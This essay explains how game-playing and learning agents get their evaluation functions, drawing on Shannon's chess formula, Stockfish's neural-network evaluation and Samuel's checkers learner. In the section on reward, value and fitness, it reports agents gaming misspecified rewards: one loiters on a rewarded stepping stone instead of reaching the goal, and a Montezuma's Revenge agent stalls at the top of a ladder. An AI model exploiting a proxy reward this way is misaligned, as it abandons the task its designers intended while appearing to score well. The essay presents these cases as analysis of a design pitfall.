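# Where agents' evaluation functions come from: learned and built-in signals of what is good

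## Why the rules of winning do not say which positions are good

An evaluation function assigns a number to a situation to measure how good it is for the agent. Chess programs contain an explicit one. Animals have something comparable in hunger, pain and pleasure, and engineers now build evaluation functions for language models that work through a task in many steps. Agents need evaluation functions because they must choose what to do before they see the result that shows whether they chose well, sometimes long before. A designer can write the function, evolution can supply it, or the agent can learn it from experience, and most systems combine these sources.

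In a very small game, five squares lie in a row, numbered one to five from the left. A player starts on square three and on each turn steps one square left or right. Stepping off the left end loses the game and stepping off the right end wins it. The *state* is the player's situation at one moment, which here is simply the square they are on. The *final outcome* is the result that the rules assign at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The rules provide no other numbers, so they don't assign one to square four.

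### What a square is worth

A learning agent receives a *reward* at each step, a number it is trained to accumulate. In this game, the natural choice is 1 for the winning step and 0 for every other. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) treat chess similarly, giving 1 to a won game, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other board position, because a player who wants to win cares about the queen only as a means of winning. A *value function* is a learned evaluation function that predicts how much reward will follow a state, given how the agent will act.

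Suppose a coin decides every step. Let V(s) be the chance of winning from square s. The coin sends the player left half the time and right half the time, so

V(s) = ½ V(s − 1) + ½ V(s + 1),

with V = 0 beyond the left end and V = 1 beyond the right. Each square is worth the average of its two neighbours. That forces the values onto a straight line from 0 to 1, and because there are six steps from one end to the other, the squares are worth 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

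If a player who always steps right replaces the coin, every square is worth exactly 1, because the player wins from anywhere. These values are correct, but they no longer rank the squares. From square three, squares two and four look equally good, and a player choosing by these numbers alone could wander back and forth indefinitely. The usual fix is to discount later wins. If a win counts for one per cent less with each move it still requires, square five is worth 0.99, square four about 0.98, and so on down to about 0.95 for square one. Under the rules, a slow win is as good as a quick one, so someone has to add the discount.

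| How the player moves | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Right two times in three | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right, 1% discount per move | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

### Working backwards from the end

The values for five squares can be worked out by hand. The general method for games is *backward induction*. It starts from finished games, whose values the rules fix. One move earlier, the player to move picks the best finish for that player, and the position takes the value of that finish. One move before that, the opponent does the same with the opposite preference. Repeating this step eventually gives every position in the game a value.

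Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, and Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that every position in such a game must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. The rules therefore determine the value of every chess position, but calculating it by checking every continuation is impractical. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 1,000 combinations of a White move and a Black reply, and that a game lasts about 40 such pairs. That makes 10^120 possible continuations from the starting position. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move (plain division puts it nearer 10^106). A dictionary with one entry per position would be far smaller, because many continuations pass through the same positions, but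 Shannon estimated that it would need roughly 10^43 entries, which is still far too many to be practical.

The obstacle is size, and it does not affect every game. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short formula identifies the lost positions. With the pile sizes written in binary, one above the other, the player about to move loses against perfect play if every column contains an even number of ones; otherwise that player can win. Piles of one, two and three matches, for example, are lost for whoever must move. Computers have also worked backwards through chess endings with only a handful of pieces and can give the exact label for any position in them, but for the rest of the game a player needs an estimate.

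### Who is going to play on

Even an exact label of a position as won, drawn or lost can leave out what a player needs to know, which is how hard the position is to win. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who look at the pieces for a moment, and then either agree to a draw or one of them resigns. To them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Everyone else finds it easy to win when a queen ahead but may find it very difficult when only a pawn ahead.

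With correct defence, the ending of king, rook and bishop against king and rook is generally a draw. So is king and rook against king and rook, and backward induction therefore gives the two endings the same value. But the defence against the extra bishop is hard. The English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly reached that ending with the bishop 27 times and won all 27, while almost nobody loses the plain rook ending. In the table above, the value of square one also depends on the player. It is worth 0.17 to the coin-tosser, 0.51 to a player who steps right two times in three, and 1 to one who never errs.

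Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, measured how far results in human chess games depart from an engine's evaluation. The study took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, scores as level to within a tenth of a pawn, and collected 16.1 million occurrences of them in games on the website Lichess from October 2025. For each position, Park calculated the skew, which is the gap between White's actual results and those predicted by the players' ratings. Because chance alone would produce some skew, Park split the player accounts into two non-overlapping groups and tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other. It did, with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean the skew carries over fully and 0 that it doesn't carry over at all. The pattern appeared again in games from June 2026.

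The typical skew is small, about two percentage points, so for most purposes a position evaluated as level can be treated as level. People who choose an opening may also understand it better than their rating suggests, and the data cannot rule this out, so the skew reflects both the position and the people who usually reach it. This seriously limits any causal claim about the position itself, but it does not weaken the argument that a position's worth depends on its players as well as the position.

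Much larger gaps appear when the two sides are unequal. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, run versions of it that start with pieces missing. One plays without its queen against an opponent who gives up only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine starts from a "resignable position", yet it scored over 86% in its first 300 or so games against titled players at about three minutes a side. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games against masters and grandmasters, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 at fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Arkell was among those who tried and did not come close. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, which gives a tired human many chances to make a mistake, and the developers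 expect its results to fall noticeably as opponents get more time. The value of the starting position therefore depends on the time limit as well as on the players.

An engine can learn values that take the opponent into account. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes how Leela's developers adjusted a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The resulting network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by fourteen wins to two, with two draws, in an unofficial match at fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had scored three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. The opponents and the engines both differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training, but it fits the idea that a handicapped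 player gains by estimating its chances against its actual opponent. Many of these positions would be lost against a perfect opponent, and a player who knew only that would have no basis for preferring one lost position to another.

### Which move earned the win

Suppose that instead of calculating, the agent learns from experience by playing many games and noting who wins. Say the coin-tossing player visits squares three, two, one, two, three, four and five, and then wins. The first two of its seven moves take it closer to defeat, and the other five take it closer to winning. The agent records only a single 1 for the whole game, which doesn't distinguish the helpful moves from the harmful ones.

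Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described this difficulty in 1961 as the *credit-assignment* problem, the problem of working out which earlier states or actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Chess has a definite criterion of success, but each success involves a vast number of decisions. Minsky asked whether, in a task with a million decisions, each could be given one-millionth of the credit. He answered that equal shares work when the decisions are sufficiently independent, but that machines built on this assumption of independence are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

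Minsky's cautionary example was a system from the 1950s that tried to learn to write computer programs. It generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it, and after each success made each instruction in that program more likely to reappear in the same place. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure guesswork. Minsky thought the credit belonged to groups of instructions that did something useful together, but the system rewarded each instruction separately.

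With only five squares, crude averaging succeeds quickly. Squares near the right end turn up in more wins, and the estimates are tolerable after about a hundred games. Averaging works less well as games get longer and the number of states grows. Minsky quoted a colleague who doubted that a machine could learn chess at all in the time available from only a win, loss or draw. Later programs showed that this was too pessimistic, but it was a fair judgement of the methods then in use. One way around the difficulty is to reward intermediate goals, which requires someone to know what they are. Another is *temporal-difference learning*, which updates the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next state, so that the effect of a win spreads backwards one step at a time.

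### Reward, value and fitness

Rewarding intermediate goals has its own danger, because it confuses reward with value. Square five is a good position, with a value of 5/6 under random play, but the reward for standing on it is 0. If a designer instead rewards the player with each square's value on every visit, a player free to choose its steps will do best by moving back and forth between squares four and five forever. It will receive 4/6 and 5/6 in turn without limit, while winning gives one final reward of 1 and ends the game.

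Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a three-state example in which even a slight confusion of this sort ruins the agent's performance. The agent starts in a waiting state, which gives no reward and which it has only a small chance of leaving on each attempt. It then moves to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, and from there to a state with a large positive reward, before returning to the waiting state. If the large reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is one in a hundred, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, a little under 1 per step. No other behaviour does better.

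Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of its true −1, because it leads to the prize. The 5 is still tiny compared with the prize, but an agent can stay on the stepping stone and collect it at every step, while the cycle averages only about 1.03 per step even with the bonus. So the agent stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible in the example. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed degree of value into reward, however slight, leads to this outcome once the prize is large enough and the wait long enough.

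The proof covers only this example. It works because the agent cannot revisit the prize often but can occupy the stepping stone as long as it likes. Many environments lack one of those features, but some have both, at least approximately. Van Roy describes an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function fitted to human preferences. The player has to climb a ladder to get to a key, but the agent climbed the ladder and stalled at the top.

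*Fitness*, unlike reward and value, applies to whole agents. Imagine a hundred players of the five-square game, each with a fixed rule for what to do on every square. An experimenter lets each play fifty games, keeps the ten with the most wins, and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of those ten. A player's fitness is its number of wins, which an evolutionary process uses to decide whether to keep or discard it. Repeated over many generations, this procedure can produce excellent players without assigning a number to any square. It gives credit only to whole players, so a successful player passes on all its rules, including those for squares it never visited.

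Natural selection works on the same principle, without an experimenter. It can favour animals that have a built-in evaluation function, but that function is itself an inherited trait and is not guaranteed to track fitness closely. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, object to earlier writers who treated "pleasure-giving" and "beneficial" as the same thing. Pleasure is not a feature of the physical environment, so an animal's ancestors had to evolve the tendency to feel it in conditions that help reproduction, and that tendency may be imperfect.

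### The evaluation that no one can learn

In a paper on simulations of evolving agents, Batali and Grundy argue that some part of every evaluation must come before learning. Learning changes behaviour, and for the changes to be improvements, something must evaluate them. If the agent learned that evaluation, a further evaluation must have guided the earlier learning, and so on. An agent cannot have an endless series of evaluations, so "at least one such system cannot be learned".

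Closing the series into a circle, with two learned evaluations each correcting the other, still leaves them in need of an outside source of value. If each of the five squares must be worth the average of its neighbours, but the 0 and the 1 at the ends are erased, any straight line of values meets the requirement. That includes a flat line, and one that slopes the wrong way and makes square one the best place on the board. Picking out the right line takes the two numbers at the ends, which have to come from outside the averaging. In 1961, Minsky warned of the practical danger that the values of a machine free to build new reward signals on top of its old ones might drift into something useless.

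Learning by imitation also requires evaluation, if the term is broad enough to include a measure of error. The learner copies a model and does not seem to judge consequences, but it still needs some measure of how far its copy is from the original, and the same question arises about where that measure comes from. With this broader meaning, however, the argument is less informative about pleasure, pain and other things that resemble motives.

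So the argument is sound, I think most readers will grant, but its conclusion is modest.

The argument requires an unlearned signal, but that signal can be extremely simple. In the five-square game, a 1 for winning is enough for a learner to work out the value of every square. The signal can also come from outside the agent, supplied by a programmer, a trainer or the rules of a game. It doesn't have to be right, either. If the 0 and the 1 at the ends were swapped, the same learning procedure would produce a player that loses as skillfully as the original player wins.

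Whether such a limited signal is enough in practice depends on how often the agent receives it. A program can learn something from each of a hundred thousand lost games, but an animal cannot learn from its own death, and by the time it has offspring, it has already made most of its decisions. It needs earlier signals, such as pain from an injury, and it cannot have learned all of them. A machine is in a similar position when its tasks are long and results are rare. Its designers must then either add intermediate rewards, with the risks that Marklund and colleagues describe, or find a way for it to learn from very little feedback.

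The agents in the following sections get their evaluations in very different ways. We can compare them by asking which part of the evaluation a designer or an evolutionary process fixed in advance, which part the agent learned, what signal it learned from, and how the arrangement goes wrong.

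## Chess: evaluation written by people, then by trained networks

The most direct way to give an agent an evaluation function is to write down what experts already believe. Chess players held that a queen is worth about nine pawns, that rooks belong on open files, and that an exposed king is a weakness. Shannon noticed that most of these maxims are claims about how to evaluate positions, and he turned a few of them into a formula. For most of the next seventy years, the strongest chess programs relied on much longer versions of it.

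### Shannon's formula

The formula adds up White's advantages and subtracts Black's, in units of one pawn:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is 1 when White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (behind its neighbours and unable to advance safely) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The 200 for the king is an artificial way of including checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would work.

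Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b7 and pawns on a6, c6, f7, g7 and h6. (Letters name the files from left to right, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.)

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings × 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rooks × 5 | 1 | 0 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights × 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
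| Pawns × 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Weak pawns × −0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Legal moves × 0.1 | 20 | 12 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | +1.8 |

Material is level, but White has the better position because Black's pawns on a6 and c6 are isolated and the rook has far more room than the bishop.

The piece values are the ones players teach to beginners. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 "merely the writer's rough estimate", and thought the maxims behind the formula held only statistically, since each probably has a counterexample. In an appendix, he lists other features that could be added, such as advanced knights, rooks on the seventh row, pins and attacks on squares near the king, and proposes setting their weights by experiment.

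A designer therefore fixes the whole evaluation in advance, and the machine "will not learn by mistakes". Shannon considered a second program that would adjust the weights based on game results, but found the methods known at the time impractical. Arthur Samuel's checkers program soon did something similar, and other researchers later tuned chess weights with genetic algorithms, which improve the settings by selection.

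### Looking ahead to a quiet position

If Black's pawn is on h7 instead of h6, the king loses a square it could have moved to, but the pawn gains a move, so Black still has 12 legal moves and the total is still +1.8. But if it is White's turn, moving the rook to d8 is checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. No term in the formula measures this, so a program finds the mate by trying the moves.

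Shannon's program would list its legal moves and the opponent's replies to each, then score the resulting positions with the formula. It would assume the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score, and play the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. This procedure, *minimax*, is backward induction that starts from estimates instead of finished games.

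Modern engines reach the same choice with less work by using *alpha-beta search*. Once the first move guarantees +1, a single reply worth −7 is enough to reject the second move, so the program can skip the other replies to it. In the best case, it scores only five of the nine positions. Without such a shortcut, looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations. Shannon estimated that this would take more than 16 minutes per move on a machine that scored one position every microsecond.

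The result also depends on where the search stops. If it stops just after White's queen captures Black's, the formula puts White nine pawns ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted to apply the formula only in *quiescent*, or quiet, positions. A position fails a crude test for this if a piece attacks a more valuable one, if any piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are available. The program would look at least two moves ahead and then follow each line of play until the position passed the test, up to a limit of about ten moves.

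Shannon could have added terms to his formula for exchanges in progress, but he thought a program would handle them better by examining the actual moves. The formula then has to cover advantages that last beyond the moves searched, such as an opponent's damaged pawn structure. The terms an evaluation function needs therefore depend on how far ahead the program searches.

Chess masters rely much less on search than chess programs do. Shannon cites an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

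### Deep Blue's eight thousand features

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a hand-written evaluation function. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in the 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. The function was still essentially a sum, but it had about 8,000 features, compared with a dozen or so in Shannon's formula. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, and others combined several facts about the position. The machine also rescaled some values during the search. For example, an exposed king matters less once the dangerous pieces have left the board.

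The designers chose the features with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and set most of the weights by hand. They used automatic methods in only a couple of places. They could adjust weights in software, but a new kind of feature generally required new hardware because the feature detectors were built into custom chips.

### How a network replaced Stockfish's formula

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, followed this tradition. Its "classical" evaluation computed a score from chess concepts that experts had written into the code. The developers tested and tuned each change on Fishtest, a system that plays versions of the engine against each other over tens of thousands of games. They used the results to decide which of the proposed terms to keep.

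In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* described an alternative to evaluation written by people. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. The idea came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network takes basic inputs, at first only which piece stands on which square, and produces a score. A typical move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine updates part of the calculation and keeps the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

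The network was still slower than the hand-written formula. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, an engine using the network typically searches about half as many positions per second. Even so, the new version gained about 93 Elo rating points over the classical version in 60,000 fast games and about 89 in 40,000 slower games. A lead of 90 points means an expected score of about 63%. These tests are the cleanest measurement of the change because the rest of the engine was nearly the same on both sides.

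For a while, Stockfish used both evaluations. On the day the network was added, another change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), restricted it to positions with fairly balanced material and left unbalanced ones to the faster formula. Stockfish 12 was the first official release with the network. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put it about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11.

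The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in the summer of 2023. In their explanation, published in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class", but it took up about a quarter of the code and was used only for positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided. In three test runs of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by about two Elo points. By then, according to the documentation, the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 19%.

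| Release | Change to the evaluation | Reported Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | Network retrained on billions of positions | At least 35 over version 12 |
| Stockfish 16 | Last release to contain the hand-written evaluation | Up to 50 over version 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | Networks only, with a small second one for easily decided positions | Up to 27 over version 16 |
| Stockfish 17 | Continued training on Leela's data | Up to 46 over version 16 |
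| Stockfish 18 | New inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 over version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 (2026, the latest) | New inputs for pairs of pawns; small network retired | Up to 44 over version 18 |

Better networks account for only part of these gains, because each release also improved the search. In an informal test reported in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, forum user Ben Krik found that Stockfish 16 with its network removed was about 30 to 40 points stronger in fast games than the last version from before the network. The developers had frozen the hand-written evaluation between those versions, so most of that improvement presumably came from the search.

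### What the network learns to predict

Each training example consists of a position and two labels. One label is the score that an engine gave the position after some searching, and the other is the result of the game in which the position occurred. The training program converts the score into an expected result p between 0 and 1, and the game result r is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's prediction towards a target

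t = λp + (1 − λ)r.

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the engine's score in the training target. A λ of 1 uses only the score, and a λ of 0 uses only the game result (Sobczyk, 2022, *Basic training procedure (train.py)*). If the engine's score implies an expected result of 0.7, the game ended in a draw (0.5) and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.65. Sobczyk's sample command sets λ to 1, so the network learns only to reproduce another evaluator's scores.

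The old restriction to quiet positions also applies, in a different form, to training networks. Sobczyk reports that networks handle positions with tactical captures poorly and that training on them makes the network worse, so the training program normally skips any position whose best move is a capture. Sobczyk describes this filter as less than ideal and does not explain why the problem occurs. Shannon's reasoning suggests that it occurs because the value of such a position depends on an exchange that only a search can follow to its end.

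At first, the scores came from Stockfish itself, searching to a moderate depth with the hand-written evaluation. A network trained on these scores can outdo that evaluation because the search adds information that the formula lacks. The two example positions both score +1.8 under Shannon's formula, but a short search separates them because one contains a mate that the search finds. A network that learns from the searched scores can come to rate the boxed-in king as a danger without searching. A contributor to the forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* makes the general point that an evaluator trained on searches that used its predecessor can be better than that predecessor. Developers can then search with the new evaluator and repeat the process.

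Stockfish soon drew on another engine, Leela Chess Zero, whose much larger network learned mainly from the results of Leela's games against itself, as AlphaZero's did. Part of the link between the projects began as an April Fools' joke. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how a developer put a Stockfish-style engine inside Leela and, to train that engine's network, wrote code that converted Leela's games into the format that Stockfish's trainer reads. The code can export Leela's evaluation of either the best move or the move played. It also uses endgame databases to correct the recorded results where the exact answer is available.

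In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data. The release notes for Stockfish 14 describe training data that combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Connor McMonigle, a developer, wrote in the thread *NNUE training set generation* that Leela had scored most of them. By version 18, the training data included over 100 billion positions scored by Leela. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network.

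Stockfish's current evaluation function is a small, fast network that imitates the evaluations another program, Leela, learned from its own games. It does not come from rules that people wrote or from Stockfish's own wins and losses. Game outcomes still shape it indirectly, through their effect on Leela's evaluations.

Stockfish can play better than Leela even though its network imitates Leela's evaluations. According to the notes for Stockfish 16, Stockfish won the main engine tournaments, and Leela was the challenger in most of the finals. Stockfish's evaluation takes little compute, so it can search many more positions than Leela, and the search corrects many of the network's errors.

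Errors in the labels are harder to remove. If Leela consistently overrates some type of position, training pushes Stockfish's network to overrate it too. Game results can counteract this only if λ is below 1 and the players in the recorded games were good enough to expose the mistake. For some data sets, mostly Leela's, Sobczyk found it useful to skip some of the positions where the score and the eventual result disagreed. Skipping them removes noise, such as good positions that a player later spoiled, but it can also remove evidence that a score was wrong.

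The meaning of Stockfish's score has also changed. Until 2022, +1 meant an advantage of one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, so the score is now explicitly a forecast about two very strong players.

### What people can and cannot write down

Hand-written evaluation has the advantage that people can inspect it. The +1.8 in the example splits into one point for Black's isolated pawns and 0.8 for White's mobility, and anyone who thinks isolated pawns matter less can lower their weight. Shannon pointed out that such changes alter a program's style, for instance by making it more concerned with positional weaknesses. Carldaman, another user in the thread about the removal, called the new network a "blackbox" that provides strength but sacrifices style. A formula also needs no training data, so a programmer can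 write one without a collection of games or a stronger engine to copy.

These advantages shrink as the function grows. Nobody can keep 8,000 features in mind at once, and in a heavily tuned engine the only justification for a weight may be that it did well in tests. Hand-written functions also depend partly on data. Shannon's maxims summarise the experience of generations of players, and Stockfish's developers tuned their formula on an enormous number of games.

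The more serious limit is that the function contains only what people can state. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, replied to Shannon that skilled players use subtle and complex concepts, which a programmer has to reduce to their simplest form. The mate on d8 is an elementary example. A programmer could subtract something for a king shut in by its own pawns, but the penalty should apply only if the opponent has a rook or queen that can reach the back row and no defender guards that row. Those conditions also have exceptions. A strong player recognises the danger without listing the conditions, and a network can learn to do the same from scored positions.

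The Stockfish tests show that even the best hand-written evaluation added almost nothing to the engine's playing strength once a good network was available. But people still decide what information the network receives. The developers had kept the old formula partly because they hoped it would supply more inputs for the network, but they reported in 2023 that this had not worked. In version 18, they added inputs that show directly which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some of the threat inputs, which had turned out to be redundant. Attacks and pawn formation were both on Shannon's list in 1950, but this time the developers specified only the inputs and let training determine what each was worth.

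## Samuel's checkers program: learned weights around one fixed term

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), published nine years after Shannon's paper, describes a checkers program that adjusted nearly all of its own weights. Samuel, who worked at IBM, gave the program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and one feature whose weight it could not change. The program learned from play how much each of the other features counted, and whether having more of it was good or bad. After eight to ten hours of machine time, it could play better than Samuel.

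### Counting pieces instead of wins

In checkers, or draughts, each side starts with twelve men, which move diagonally forwards and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. A man that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king and can also move backwards. A player who cannot move loses, nearly always because they have no pieces left, but sometimes because all their remaining pieces are blocked.

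This happens only once in a game, and usually too far ahead for a search to reach. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move. The program normally looked three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when captures were pending, up to a limit of 20. If it could have searched far enough, it would only have had to check whether it was still in the game. Because it couldn't, it checked whether it had gained a piece, and when no capture was in sight it looked for smaller advantages that tend to lead to one.

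The score is a weighted sum, like Shannon's. One term is piece advantage, in which a king counts for one and a half men. Samuel adjusted this term so that it rewards trading pieces when a side is ahead and penalizes it when that side is behind. The program picks sixteen more terms from a list of 38 and sets their weights itself. Samuel had also tried scores that ignored the usual checkers concepts and measured, for example, how the pieces were spread around the board, but none of them worked.

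### Checking a score against a later one

Samuel's program had only its own score to judge a position by, so it used search to produce a better score for comparison. The further ahead a program looks, the less the crudeness of its score matters, so the program could use the score from a search to correct the one it computed directly from the board. Stockfish's developers later used a similar method to train their networks.

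At each turn, the program scores the position without searching ahead and stores the score, along with what each term contributed. After it moves and the opponent replies, it searches from the new position and subtracts the stored score from the search's score. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If delta is positive, the earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that counted in the program's favour should have had more weight and those that counted against it should have had less. A negative delta means the opposite. Richard Sutton, who later developed temporal-difference learning as a general method, called this program the method's earliest and best-known use.

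The program does not change the weights directly. For each term, it keeps a running correlation C between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta. After each update,

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N,

where s is 1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they disagree. N grows with the number of times the program has used the term, from a minimum of 16 to a maximum of 256, so recent games always have some influence.

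A simplified example has two learned terms, mobility and control of the centre, with weights of 16 and 4. The sides have equal pieces. The program is two moves ahead on mobility and three squares behind in the centre, so it stores a score of 2 × 16 − 3 × 4 = 20. A move and a reply later, the search returns 35, so delta is 35 − 20 = +15.

| | Mobility | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the stored score | +32 | −12 |
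| Same sign as delta? | Yes | No |
| Correlation before | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correlation after (N = 16) | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Weight before | 16 | 4 |
| Weight after | 16 | 2 |

The term with the highest correlation always gets the maximum weight, 16 (2^4) in this example. The other weights are smaller powers of two, and here the exponent is proportional to the term's correlation. The centre's correlation is now about 0.29 times mobility's, and 0.29 × 4 rounds to 1, so its weight becomes 2^1. The new weights raise the earlier position's score from 20 to 26, which is closer to 35.

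The weights Samuel published after 42 games fit this proportional rule. The top term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18, while the twelfth had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2^4. A correlation 4.5 times as large gave a weight more than 16,000 times as large. If a term's correlation falls below zero, the program reverses the term's sign, so Samuel did not need to know in advance which features were good.

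The built-in term affects all the others through delta. When a search finds that the program is about to win a man, piece advantage raises the later score, and the program credits the terms that were favourable beforehand. It doubles its corrections when the piece count changes and quadruples them when delta is large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. The learned terms therefore come to predict, among other things, which side will win pieces.

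### Two players and a reserve list

Samuel had little success when a single program learned while playing both sides, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusts its weights after every move, and Beta keeps the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha wins, or is ahead when the game stops, Beta copies Alpha's weights. If Beta wins, Alpha gets a black mark. After three black marks, the program sets Alpha's largest learned weight to zero. This drastic change is meant to move Alpha away from settings that no small adjustment improves.

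The procedure therefore uses the result of the game only to judge a complete set of weights, which makes the result closer to fitness than to a reward for particular moves. Most of the learning comes from delta, the difference between one mid-game estimate and another.

The program also changes which terms it uses. After each move, it records a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks moves to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaces it. On average, one term is replaced every eight moves, so with 22 terms in reserve, a removed term returns to use about 176 moves later.

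Samuel wrote all 38 terms. Twenty-seven were simple features, such as the number of safe moves or of kings in the centre, and the rest were yes-or-no combinations of two features. Combining every pair of simple terms in all four possible ways would have produced 1,404 terms, so he tried only a few. The combinations proved useful, and the term with the largest published weight combined safe mobility with control of the centre. He left out some ideas that experts seemed to use, because he could not define them precisely enough to program. He would have preferred the program to generate its own terms, but knew of no satisfactory way to do it.

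### Why the program could not learn the value of a piece

Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage, though the program could discover the sign and size of every other weight. He explained that the sign of piece advantage is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program plays give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning only makes it better at this.

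Comparing scores with later scores can't determine which of the two games the program should be playing. If every weight in the evaluation changes sign, the scores, the terms' contributions, and the deltas calculated from the same positions all change sign too. The contributions therefore agree with delta exactly as often as before, so a program that plays to lose its pieces can pass the consistency test as easily as one that plays to keep them. The choice between them has to come from outside the test, just as the 0 and the 1 at the ends of the five-square board determined which way its values sloped.

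Samuel described a second gap in a footnote. The procedure tries to make the score of the present position match the score of a later one, and a score that never changes does this perfectly. For example, a program could count the squares on the board. The count would never change, so delta would always be zero, but the score would have nothing to do with playing well. Samuel wrote that the forced inclusion of piece advantage prevents this.

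The fixed term for piece advantage makes it harder for the program to learn a score that hardly changes, because a capture changes the score unless another term offsets it. But the learned terms could offset it, leaving the fixed term with almost no effect. Suppose a man is worth a fixed 100 points and, in the positions that actually arise, each extra man comes with about two extra moves. If the learned weight on mobility drifted to −50, winning a man would add 100 points for the man and subtract about 100 for the moves. The score would hardly change, and because the program ignores small values of delta, it would make few corrections to the weights.

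It is hard to tell how likely this was in practice. None of Samuel's terms simply counts pieces, so exact cancellation would take a coincidence. The program also sets its weights from correlations rather than searching directly for the weights that make delta smallest, so it has no particular tendency towards a flat score. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine, and it would make the program value pieces less than Samuel intended, with no sign of trouble in its deltas.

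The games between Alpha and Beta gave some protection against a meaningless score. An Alpha with such a score should lose to a Beta with a sensible one, collect black marks and have its largest learned weight set to zero. Samuel saw this step as a way to escape a local peak, but it could equally have moved the program away from a score that was consistent but irrelevant to winning. A more reliable solution is to fix the values of finished games, so that every chain of later scores must eventually match a real win or loss. Samuel's program tested separately for a player who could not move, but few of its searches would have reached that point.

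### Two series of 28 games

For the first test, Samuel chose 16 terms arbitrarily and gave them equal weights. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games against Beta and lost 12.

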